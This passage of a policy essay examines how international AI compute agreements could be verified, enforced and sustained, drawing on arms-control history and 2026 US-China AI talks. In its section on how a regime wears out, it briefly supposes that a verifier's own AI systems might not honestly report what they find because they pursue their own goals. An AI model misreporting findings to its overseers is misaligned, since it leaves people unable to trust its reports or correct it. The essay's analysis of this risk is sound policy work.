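The commission did little to resolve the dispute. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, said it was a forum for ambiguities, but the problem was violations (the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*). The commission may not have had a fair chance, however. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, notes that the Reagan administration heavily played down the commission's role between 1981 and 1985, and that public accusations of cheating made useful discussion harder. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* said the radar had become a matter of "face" for both sides.

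Washington had more success by withholding something Moscow wanted. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) said that a new treaty on long-range weapons was impossible until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted that treaty and eventually agreed to dismantle the radar. The six-year delay was tolerable because such radars take years to build and are easy to destroy in a war.

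### North Korea and Iran

The IAEA can take a dispute to the UN Security Council, which has the power to impose sanctions. In 1992 the agency's measurements suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium. Inspectors asked to visit two sites that seemed to store nuclear waste, and North Korea refused, calling them military buildings. The agency's Board of Governors backed a special inspection on 25 February 1993. North Korea gave notice on 12 March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Board found it in breach on 1 April. By 11 May the Security Council had called on North Korea to comply, with 13 votes in favour and two abstentions, according to the United Nations.

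The sequence took 75 days, and nobody used a veto. But the resolution carried no penalty, and North Korea still did not let the inspectors into the two sites. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for some years. When the dispute returned, North Korea threatened war in response to possible sanctions, as RFE/RL (2003) reported. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Iran's case has moved more slowly. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025 because it had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had been investigating since 2018. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* says the Board then three times put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. It voted to do so on 9 September 2026, 454 days after the finding. In that time, a developer could complete 15 consecutive forbidden training runs of 29 days each.

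Russia and China voted against the report and can veto any sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The same step led to a series of sanctions resolutions after 2006, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). But relations between the permanent members have changed since then. The Council would be even less useful against the United States or China, since each could veto action against itself.

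### Syria's chemical weapons

On 1 October 2016 a cylinder of chlorine hit the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had a mission that could establish whether a chemical weapon had been used, but not who had used it. A separate joint investigation with the UN could identify those responsible until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The OPCW's members voted in June 2018 to create their own attribution team, which began work a year later.

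The OPCW confirmed in February 2022 that the cylinder was a weapon (OPCW (2022)). In January 2026 the attribution team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped it, injuring 35 named people (EEAS's *Syria* (2026)). That was more than nine years after the attack and a year after the government responsible fell. The team took less time over the 2018 attack on Douma, which killed 43 people, but didn't report its findings until January 2023 (OPCW (2023)).

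The members avoided the veto by voting among themselves. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions (DW, *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog*). But they could not expel Syria, and the suspension did not make its government declare everything. Real progress came only after that government fell in December 2024. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to *Assad's chemical legacy* (Defence24). The OPCW's executive council restored Syria's rights that July (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights*, 2026), although 19 of the 26 disputed points in Syria's original declaration were still unresolved in August.

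An AI agreement could copy the OPCW's voting rule and should create its attribution team before it needs one. But a body that no single power can block will probably be able to impose only mild penalties, since powerful states are unlikely to join if it can impose harsher ones.

### Acting before the violation is complete

A response can prevent a violation only if

detection time + decision time + response time < breakout time

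The table applies this to the alarm at the declared data centre. The durations are invented, and would be very short by IAEA or OPCW standards.

| Stage | Ordinary procedure | Pause first, investigate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect the work | 1 day | 1 day |
| Technical clarification | 3 days | During the pause |
| Records and re-running | 5 days | During the pause |
| Special visit | 3 days | During the pause |
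| Finding | 3 days | During the pause |
| Political decision | 7 days | During the pause |
| Operator stops the work | 1 day | 1 day |
| Total before the work stops | 23 days | 2 days |

If the violation takes 29 days, the ordinary procedure stops it with six days to spare. That margin disappears if the verifier relies on weekly inspections instead of sensors, because detection can then take seven days. A year later, at the rate of algorithmic progress assumed earlier, the same run would take five days. The ordinary procedure would then be 18 days too late, and only an immediate pause would work.

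Baker and colleagues include such precautionary pauses for extreme cases. As violations get shorter, pauses would have to become routine, and the parties would have to agree to them in advance.

A pause won't stop work at a hidden data centre, because the verifier doesn't know which breakers to open. The parties have to act on earlier signs, such as missing chips or suspicious construction, while the site is still months from use. Harack and colleagues rate agreements on detecting and responding to AI emergencies as unverifiable today, and only "maybe" verifiable after five years of serious effort.

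### Possible responses

How sure a government should be depends on what it plans to do. Let *C* be the harm from acting against an honest party, and *B* the harm prevented by stopping a real cheat. Acting makes sense if

chance of cheating > C ÷ (B + C)

If *B* is 20 times *C*, a 5 percent chance is enough, so a single alarm (14 percent) would justify a short pause. If the response could start a war that would do nine times as much harm as the violation, the government should be 90 percent sure, so even two independent alarms (72 percent) would not be enough.

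**An agreed shutdown** is the fastest response and the easiest to reverse. But if a single alarm were enough to trigger one, about six out of seven pauses would affect honest operators. A three-week pause at a site with 100,000 H100s would cost about $100 million in lost use. A rival could also make accusations just to slow a competitor down. Requiring the accuser to switch off the same number of its own chips during the investigation could help prevent this.

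**Cutting off the supply of chips** has a precedent in the OPCW's November 2023 decision to restrict transfers of chemicals to Syria (OPCW 2023). It would slow a cheat's future growth but not affect a training run already under way. It would also be one-sided, because the United States and its allies could cut off much of China's supply, while China could do little to America's. Each cut-off would strengthen China's case for making its own chips.

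Under **matching steps**, if one side trains a forbidden model, the other may do the same without anyone's permission. This removes much of the reward for cheating but doubles the number of dangerous models. If the alarm was false, the side that responds commits the first real violation. A limited version would allow one matching training run and leave the other limits in place, although the responding side might still finish its model weeks after the violator.

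**Sanctions** can be scaled up or down and are much less dangerous than force. They work too slowly to stop even a 29-day run, so they are mainly useful as a deterrent. They would also hurt both economies, and a government that expected a permanent lead in AI might accept that damage.

**Sabotage** is the most dangerous option. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable its projects. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks on a training run to physical strikes on data centres. It is attractive because it requires no vote and no cooperation from the cheat, and could stop a run within hours.

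Sabotage requires knowing where the training run is and what it is for, so it depends on the same uncertain evidence as every other response. A government that acted whenever two independent alarms went off would attack an honest party more than a quarter of the time. The target could not easily tell a limited attack from the start of a war, and might retaliate against data centres, power grids or cities. Sabotage would also come too late if training had already finished.

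The threat could also undermine verification, because a list of declared data centres would show an attacker what to target. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. That is a fair point, but both countries could still have retaliated after an attack on those bases, whereas a state that lost its main data centres might lose the AI race for good.

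An attack can lead a country to shut inspectors out, as happened in Iran. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the Board's finding of June 2025, and the United States soon joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, and Iran then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further (The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). By November 2026, inspectors had been unable to track that stockpile for about 18 months (Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*).

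### Agreeing on breaches in advance

During a dispute, each side will favour the definition of a breach that suits it. The article in War on the Rocks therefore proposes that the parties agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be. The table sketches how they might do so, comparing unexplained computing over a rolling year with the computing used in the smallest forbidden training run.

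| What the verifier establishes | Category | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A mistaken declaration, corrected within a week | Error | A note in the record |
| Unexplained computing worth up to a tenth of a forbidden run | Discrepancy | Records and a special visit |
| More than a tenth, or refusal of entry for 24 hours | Suspected breach | Immediate pause at the site |
| A forbidden run, or continued refusal of entry | Significant breach | Agreed penalties |

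For a limit of 10²⁶ operations, 10,000 chips would take 29 days to do a tenth of a forbidden run. Counting over a whole year stops a cheat from taking a little every month. As another defence against repeated ambiguous violations, Baker and colleagues suggest imposing part of a penalty, or the full penalty with some probability, when the evidence is incomplete. That might deter cheats, but it would also mean knowingly punishing some honest parties, so it suits fines better than sanctions.

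The agreement also has to specify how a party can put a breach right. In the radar dispute, Washington insisted that Moscow tear down the radar rather than just halt construction. Deleting a forbidden model would be less convincing, since copies may survive. The violator may instead have to, for example, give the other parties access to the model or let them train an equivalent one.

Penalties also need a rule that stops a violator's allies from blocking them. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a participant complained of serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned the following month, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

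## What keeps a regime in force for decades

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, after a change of president. Seven years later, UN sanctions on Iran were restored under a rule that could get around a veto, but no rule could have kept the United States in the deal. Since 2018 great powers have withdrawn from three important agreements and let a fourth expire, and in each case at least one government no longer wanted the agreement.

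### Four agreements that ended or lost their main members

The INF Treaty lasted 31 years. Its inspections stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided. American intelligence later concluded that Russia was developing a banned cruise missile, and Washington began pressing Moscow about it in 2013. Russia replied that the treaty did not cover the missile's range, as The Moscow Times reported. The United States gave notice on 2 February 2019, and both governments suspended their participation that day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The treaty ended on 2 August. The U.S. Department of War's *U.S. Withdraws From Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) gives Russia's violations as the reason for the withdrawal. President Trump had also complained that China, which had never joined, was free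 to build such missiles. The Arms Control Association judged in *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019) that neither side had made a serious effort to save the treaty.

The Treaty on Open Skies let 34 countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, and they made more than 1,500 flights after it took effect in 2002. From 2014, Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed exclave on the Baltic, to 500 km. It also closed a strip along its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia to flights. The United States cited Russian breaches when it announced in May 2020 that it would leave, and it left on 22 November. Davis notes in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that no other member suggested the breaches were serious enough to endanger the treaty. Russia announced in January 2021 that it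 would leave too (Fiorenza, 2021), and did so that December. The treaty stayed in force among the other 32 members, but it no longer covered the two largest nuclear powers.

The United States left the Iran deal on 8 May 2018, while the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the limits. In *Remarks by President Trump on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2018), Trump said Iran could come close to a bomb "even if Iran fully complies". He objected to the limits' expiry dates and to the lack of an unqualified right to inspect military sites. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

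New START ended in stages. Inspections stopped in March 2020 and never resumed. In February 2021, the United States and Russia extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe the limits informally for another year, but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). American officials wanted a treaty that also covered Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refused to negotiate, arguing that the two larger nuclear powers should cut first. AP's *With US-Russia nuclear treaty set to expire* (2026) reported that Trump called New START badly negotiated and said it was "being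 grossly violated".

Russia's foreign minister said after the expiry that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did, but neither side can send inspectors to check. By October, for the first time since the 1970s, Washington and Moscow had no arms-limitation treaty, informal understanding or negotiations, according to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* (2026). The 1971 agreement on reporting nuclear accidents was still in force. Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports only a pledge of further dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

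### Agreements that survived

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has 191 members. It has outlasted Iraq's secret programme, North Korea's departure and three failed review conferences in a row. After the latest failure, in May 2026, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out that the legal obligations remain (United Nations, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*, 2026). The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and none has left, although Syria used chemical weapons while a member.

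The nuclear test ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not, including the United States, China and Russia. A preparatory commission has built the treaty's sensor network anyway. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), from the body that runs the network, puts total budgets since 1997 at about $3.1 billion. At the end of 2025, 293 of the 321 planned stations met the commission's standards. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. States could likewise start monitoring AI provisionally, before they agree on binding limits.

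These agreements have many members, so one departure does not end them. They also require less of the great powers. The NPT lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, the chemical convention banned weapons that most armies had stopped valuing, and the test-ban network only monitors for nuclear explosions. The INF Treaty and New START, by contrast, limited weapons that Washington and Moscow still wanted. A limit on frontier AI would be more like those two, which is discouraging, although seven agreements are too few to prove much.

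### Failures of detection and failures of will

Undetected cheating was not the cause in any of the four cases. The United States found the Russian missile without inspectors, and every Open Skies member knew about Russia's limit on flights over Kaliningrad because Russia had imposed it openly. Better sensors would have changed little, as Panda and McKeon would expect.

Detection failed badly elsewhere. Iraq hid an enrichment programme, the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons and Syria kept chemical weapons it had not declared. The treaties they broke are all still in force, and Iraq's case led to stronger inspections. A treaty's age is therefore poor evidence that its members are keeping it. (The record is also biased, since a violation that nobody discovers cannot make anyone leave.)

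The two kinds of failure affect each other. Six years of fruitless complaints about the Russian missile gave American opponents of the INF Treaty an easy argument. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) warns that without New START's data exchange and regular commission, each side is more likely to plan for the worst. Good verification can leave a treaty's opponents with fewer arguments, but it cannot create political support for the treaty.

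### How quickly the parties must find cheating

The payoff table for states A and B treated restraint as a single decision. In reality governments can reconsider it every month, and a government that cheats today risks losing the benefits of cooperation later. Let

- *T* be a state's monthly payoff from cheating while the other side restrains itself
- *C* be its monthly payoff when both restrain themselves
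- *P* be its monthly payoff after the agreement has collapsed
- *d* be the weight it gives next month's payoff compared with this month's
- *L* be the number of months before the other side discovers the cheating and stops restraining itself.

An honest state gets *C* every month, which is worth *C*/(1 − *d*) in total. A cheat gets *T* for *L* months and *P* from then on, which is worth

[*T*(1 − *d*^*L*) + *P* × *d*^*L*] ÷ (1 − *d*)

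Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if

*d*^*L* ≥ (*T* − *C*) ÷ (*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *C* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is one half. If *d* is 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.53 after six months and 0.48 after seven, so the other party has to detect cheating and respond within six months. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Longest delay that still deters cheating |
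|---|---|
| *T* = 5, *C* = 3, *P* = 1, *d* = 0.9 | 6 months |
| A more patient government (*d* = 0.99) | 68 months |
| A bigger reward for cheating (*T* = 9) | 2 months |
| Extra benefits for members (*C* = 4) | 13 months |
| A 5 percent chance each month that the agreement ends for some other reason | 4 months |

The last row shows why confidence in an agreement matters. If governments expect it to collapse anyway, they have less to lose by cheating, so the same inspectors deter them less.

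The delay lasts until the other side responds, which may be long after it has the evidence. In the INF case, the United States kept to the limits for six years after it first complained. That is more than 68 months, so with these invented payoffs even the patient government would have gained by cheating.

### When a short lead becomes permanent

The condition assumes that the other side can end the cheat's advantage by returning to the race. Suppose instead that three months of undetected work gives the cheat an unbeatable lead, worth 10 a month forever. With *d* at 0.9, honesty is worth 30 in total. Cheating is worth about 18 if the other side responds after two months, but about 86 if it responds after three. By then the lead is unbeatable, so the threat of a renewed race doesn't deter cheating. Greater patience doesn't help either, because the cheat also does better than an honest state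 in every later month.

Governments would be unsure whether a lead could be permanent. If the response comes after three months, a cheating government's expected payoff exceeds 30 once it thinks its lead has more than a 14 percent chance of being permanent. The threshold rises to only 22 percent for a government that cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Many people who work on frontier AI would put the chance above 22 percent, so the verifier has to find a violation before it is complete.

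The state leading in AI has the least reason to join a monitoring regime. War on the Rocks points out that a state that expects to fall behind may welcome advance warning of a rival's training runs, while the leader would only weaken its advantage by giving such warning. Monitoring is therefore most plausible while neither side can be sure that a lead would last.

### Fixed terms and withdrawal

A treaty with a fixed term can expire before governments agree on a replacement. New START allowed only one extension, to 2026, and the United States and Russia let those five years pass without negotiating a new treaty. A known end date also makes late cheating safer. If the other side needs six months to respond, it can't punish cheating that starts in the last six months. Each government may then cheat a little earlier in case the other does, and in a simple model this reasoning repeats until neither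 cooperates even at the start. Real governments rarely reason so mechanically, but the risk does grow as the end approaches.

The NPT began with a 25-year term, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. An indefinite term removes the expiry date but makes some governments reluctant to sign, especially when nobody knows what AI will look like in ten years. A rolling term might be a reasonable compromise. The agreement would always have, say, five years left unless a party gave notice that it wanted to stop renewing.

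Withdrawal clauses give less protection than they seem to. The INF Treaty and Open Skies both required six months' notice, and the NPT requires three. But the United States and Russia both suspended the INF Treaty on the day the United States gave notice, so the six months delayed only the formal ending. Davis explains that the Trump administration gave notice on Open Skies in May 2020, which ensured that the United States would be out before a new president could take office. The administration also ignored conditions that Congress had written into law.

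Under an AI agreement, a government could use the notice period before withdrawal to prepare data and code, then start a forbidden training run as soon as the period ended. The notice would be more useful if inspectors stayed until the last day and unused chips remained under seal. Exporters could also reserve the right to demand their chips back from a state that withdraws. In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged suppliers of nuclear equipment to reserve a similar right over states that left their safeguards agreements. Such a clause would bind importers of AI chips, but not a country that makes its own.

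### Changing the rules without reopening the treaty

NPT members hold a review conference every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus, so any member can block it. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Today, 2026) reports that the United States did so in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East, Russia in 2022 over references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied, and Iran in 2026 over a sentence about its own programme. The United States tried to save the paragraphs on improving the review process by moving them into a separate decision, but China and Russia refused. The next conference is in 2031. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, finds that members strongly support the treaty in speeches but follow through weakly.

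The NPT can survive with review conferences only every five years because its main obligations do not depend on numbers that go out of date. An AI compute limit does depend on such a number, and with algorithms improving sixfold a year, a threshold left unchanged for five years would end up almost 8,000 times too high.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better way to update its rules. Its list of the most dangerous chemicals is in an annex, and members can change technical parts of the annexes without ratifying an amendment. If the executive council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change goes through. Otherwise, all the members decide at a conference. After the nerve agent Novichok poisoned five people in England in 2018, the members added that family of chemicals to the list, and the change took effect in June 2020.

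That was quick for a treaty, but it still took 27 months from the first poisoning, long enough for an AI threshold to become more than 50 times too high. An AI agreement could let a technical committee change its thresholds by up to a factor of ten a year and require governments to approve larger changes. Without that limit, the committee could in effect write a new treaty by changing a number.

### Money and staff

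The test-ban network shows how a regime can weaken without anyone deciding to end it. At the end of 2025, its members had paid 84 percent of that year's dues, down from about 95 percent a year earlier, leaving roughly $22 million unpaid, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They also froze the 2026 budget at $139 million, so inflation will reduce what it can buy. The equipment is aging, and the organisation warns that it cannot keep running machines past their useful life. More than 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support in 2025.

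Members did return $9.9 million of an earlier surplus to help keep the stations going. An AI verifier would need much more, since even ten resident inspectors at each large data centre would add up to thousands of people. A levy on chips could avoid yearly arguments over dues. At $30,000 a chip, a 1 percent levy on the two million chips that the invented country buys each year would raise $600 million. But the levy would also create a conflict of interest, because the verifier would gain financially from rising chip sales, which it may have to restrict.

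Inspectors lose their skills if they don't inspect. The test-ban body cannot yet carry out real on-site inspections, so it relies on exercises. It scheduled one in Namibia for 2026, which would be the first of its kind since 2014. The chemical weapons inspectorate normally limits staff to seven years. These limits bring in people with recent experience and make it harder for one country to build lasting influence, but they also push out people who have learned how cheats behave. Technical knowledge dates quickly in AI, so short terms for engineers and longer ones for investigators might work better.

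### Laws, benefits and new members

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member to make its prohibitions part of domestic criminal law. Such laws bind companies directly, and companies build their record-keeping around them. The laws can also remain in force after a treaty ends. An AI agreement could use national laws to require chip registration and reporting of large training runs, so that each government would still know what its own companies were doing if the international agreement collapsed. Domestic law is less effective at stopping a president from leaving a treaty, as the US withdrawal from Open Skies showed.

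Benefits for members raise *C*, the payoff from mutual restraint. In the table, raising it from 3 to 4 more than doubled the tolerable delay. Countries in the test-ban network get its data, training and software, and some use the data for tsunami warnings. Since 2000, the chemical convention has barred members from selling certain chemicals to non-members, which gives chemical companies a reason to want their country to be a member. Members of an AI agreement could get easier access to chips, cloud computing and safety research. These rewards would attract countries that import AI but matter less to a country with its own chip factories and leading AI companies.

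Countries that never joined a treaty can cause it to collapse. China had no obligations under either the INF Treaty or New START, but its growing arsenal gave Washington a reason to abandon the INF Treaty and not replace New START. Outsiders would become important sooner in AI because training costs fall quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the price of computing falls about 30 percent a year. Combined with sixfold yearly progress in algorithms, this would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $160,000 in three years. Small runs may not gain that much, but an agreement between two countries would still need many more members within a few years.

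The nuclear test ban treaty cannot take effect until all 44 named states ratify it, so each one has a veto, and the treaty is still not in force after 30 years. An AI agreement could avoid this by starting with the few states that have the largest stocks of chips, and requiring each newcomer to declare its own stock before it receives any benefits. Late joiners will probably ask for limits as high as those of the founders, as China has done in a different form with nuclear weapons. It would help the founders to settle the formula for these limits early, while the newcomers' stocks are still small.

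### How an AI regime would wear out

Arms control equipment also ages, but it usually measures the same thing throughout its life, so a seismometer from 1997 can still detect an explosion. A detector trained on the power pattern of one AI chip may be useless on the next, and Nvidia releases a new generation every year or two. Each generation would need new recordings of permitted work, new tests with hidden training and new checks for backdoors. The test-ban organisation expects to revise its maintenance plan every six years, which would span several generations of AI chips.

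Limits on computing hardware may eventually have to cover ordinary computers too. Plan A, a proposal for a US-Chinese agreement on AI chips discussed on Astral Codex Ten, estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the world's phones and personal computers. Nobody could assemble that many in secret, and the largest decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. But if efficiency improved sixfold a year even on hardware so poorly suited to training, the share would fall below 0.05 percent in three years. Plan A would respond to rapid growth in consumer hardware by capping sales or redesigning the chips so that they cannot train AI.

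AI can also help inspectors search millions of records for inconsistencies and help cheats forge records without any. Whether inspectors or cheats will gain more is hard to predict. A cheat can test its forgeries against its own copy of a published detector, but it has to fool several detectors for months. The state with the better AI will probably be better at both detection and forgery, so its rival could feel less and less able to check it, even if the sensors still worked perfectly. Giving both states the same detection software would help a little. The verifier would also have to make sure that its own AI systems report what they find. It can't safely assume they will if the agreement exists because AI systems sometimes pursue their own goals.

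### Abuse and concentration of power

A lasting regime can itself become dangerous. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose secrets, slow innovation and centralise information and power. Inspections have been misused before. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. By then the inspectors had left the country, and the UN replaced their organisation later that year.

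Critics of Plan A fear it would create a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten replies that the plan mostly regulates a few chip factories, their large customers and data centres, much as the United States regulates the makers and sellers of addictive medicines. Those rules cause a lot of irritating paperwork and occasional shortages, but they have not made the country a police state. The essay accepts that Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) would be a real loss of freedom.

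The comparison is convincing for today's chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each. It becomes weaker as training gets cheaper. To keep catching equally dangerous models, the verifier would have to monitor sites with 1,000 chips, then university clusters and perhaps one day personal computers. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to large-scale computing partly to leave smaller activities alone. A treaty could make that limit binding by setting a minimum size below which the verifier has no authority, and requiring national parliaments to approve any reduction. The verifier would then miss some dangerous models, but elected politicians would have to decide openly how much surveillance to accept in order to catch them.

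Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt AI chips at any time. This would make secret violations harder, but it would also give two governments power over data centres in countries that had no say. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Requiring more approvals makes abuse harder but slows the response to a real violation, so the number required could depend on the action. One party might be able to order a pause of a few days, while a longer shutdown would need a majority that included countries other than the United States and China.

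A sunset clause can end a regime that is no longer needed. AI may turn out to be easier to control than people feared, but by then inspectors' jobs will depend on the regime, it will protect established companies from new competitors, and governments will be used to having its data. With an expiry date, anyone who wants to keep the regime has to argue for it. But expiry dates were also one of Trump's main complaints about the Iran deal, and when New START expired, its limits and inspection rights ended on the same day.

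Negotiators could set separate expiry dates for an agreement's restrictions and its monitoring. Limits on training and powers to shut down chips might lapse every three years unless the parties renewed them, while chip counts and data exchanges continued for several years longer. If the parties let the limits lapse, each could still see whether the other was starting to race toward more advanced AI.

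## What the United States and China might accept

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up an incident channel, but had not agreed to limit AI development. Their presidents had met three times that year, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet again in Miami in December.

### Three summits

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments on AI. Bessent described its purpose narrowly, as sharing "best practices" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September, UDN reported.

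Trump opposed limits on AI before the Washington summit. On 24 September he posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China felt the same. Xi told him at the White House that day that the two countries should keep AI development "always under human control" (Los Angeles Times, *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026). After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and put its lead at one to two years (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

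The American position softened a little in November. On the 10th, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Nine days later in Shenzhen, Xi again called for human control of AI, according to Chinese state media cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent then said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

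Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. An officer who approves a machine's plan after two seconds would satisfy the wording. The two governments could agree on this quickly because it requires almost nothing of them.

The second round of the AI dialogue, scheduled for 27 November, was supposed to be more specific. Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three likely topics in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: a shared scale for classifying AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a larger role for China and other countries in AI governance. It wanted the reporting rules to include consequences for governments that ignored them, which is more than American officials have asked for in public. Neither government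 appears to have published an outcome.

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Trump's party had just lost both houses of Congress, and in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Guo Shan of Hutong Research said this left Trump less able to deliver what he promised. A formal treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

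### What each side says about slowing down

In September, Bessent gave the usual American argument against a pause: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*). Asked in a 2025 interview whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, partly because China might carry on (AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*).

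Verification could ease both men's worry by showing whether China had paused. It would do much less to persuade Trump, who told reporters in September that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". Inspections cannot resolve that objection, because it is about giving up a lead.

Chinese officials say they want AI under human control, but they have not publicly offered to slow down either. Xi's phrase does not specify who would control it. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, warns that Chinese calls for "secure and controllable" technology can mean protecting users, or protecting China's own industry from foreign threats. NDTV Profit reported that Victor Gao, vice-president of a Beijing think tank, said China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance".

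Chinese scholars tend to be more interested in cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called continued dialogue a strategic necessity, but accepted that it would not end the competition. In April, Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, joined American scholars on Capitol Hill to warn of existential risks from AI (I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026)). Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that developers should keep tamper-evident records of what their models do, and that cryptography can prove facts to outsiders without revealing weights or data. American verification researchers say much the same. But scholars' support for such tools does not commit the ministries and security services that would have to let them into Chinese data centres.

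### Six proposals

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander propose the most modest plan, in an article the Brookings Institution published in July. They want officials and technical experts to meet regularly and compare how they test models for a few dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They would keep chips, open models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda, and they do not aim for shared norms. Their example of success is Biden and Xi's 2024 statement about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. Each country already wanted that policy, so the governments had to negotiate only when and how to announce it.

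*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. He also thinks experts can tell in conversation whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a risk, which is useful even if they don't trust the other side's promises.

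Neither plan needs verification, because neither requires a commitment from either government. Both plans would work well if the governments are careless mainly because they don't know how to be careful. If each is neglecting safety because it fears losing the race, better testing methods will not remove that fear, although learning that the other side tests its models might reduce it. Sheehan accepts that his approach may not be enough.

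In a paper that the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih and colleagues start from the claims a government might want to check. They discuss three approaches, which they consider complementary. Oversight-based verification corresponds roughly to the work of auditors and inspectors, proof-based verification to cryptographic evidence about a computation, and infrastructure-based verification to checks on chips and data centres. They do not present any of the three approaches as ready for a treaty. The paper's main political value may be that Chinese and Western scholars wrote it together, so officials on each side can read about verification without taking it as a demand from the other.

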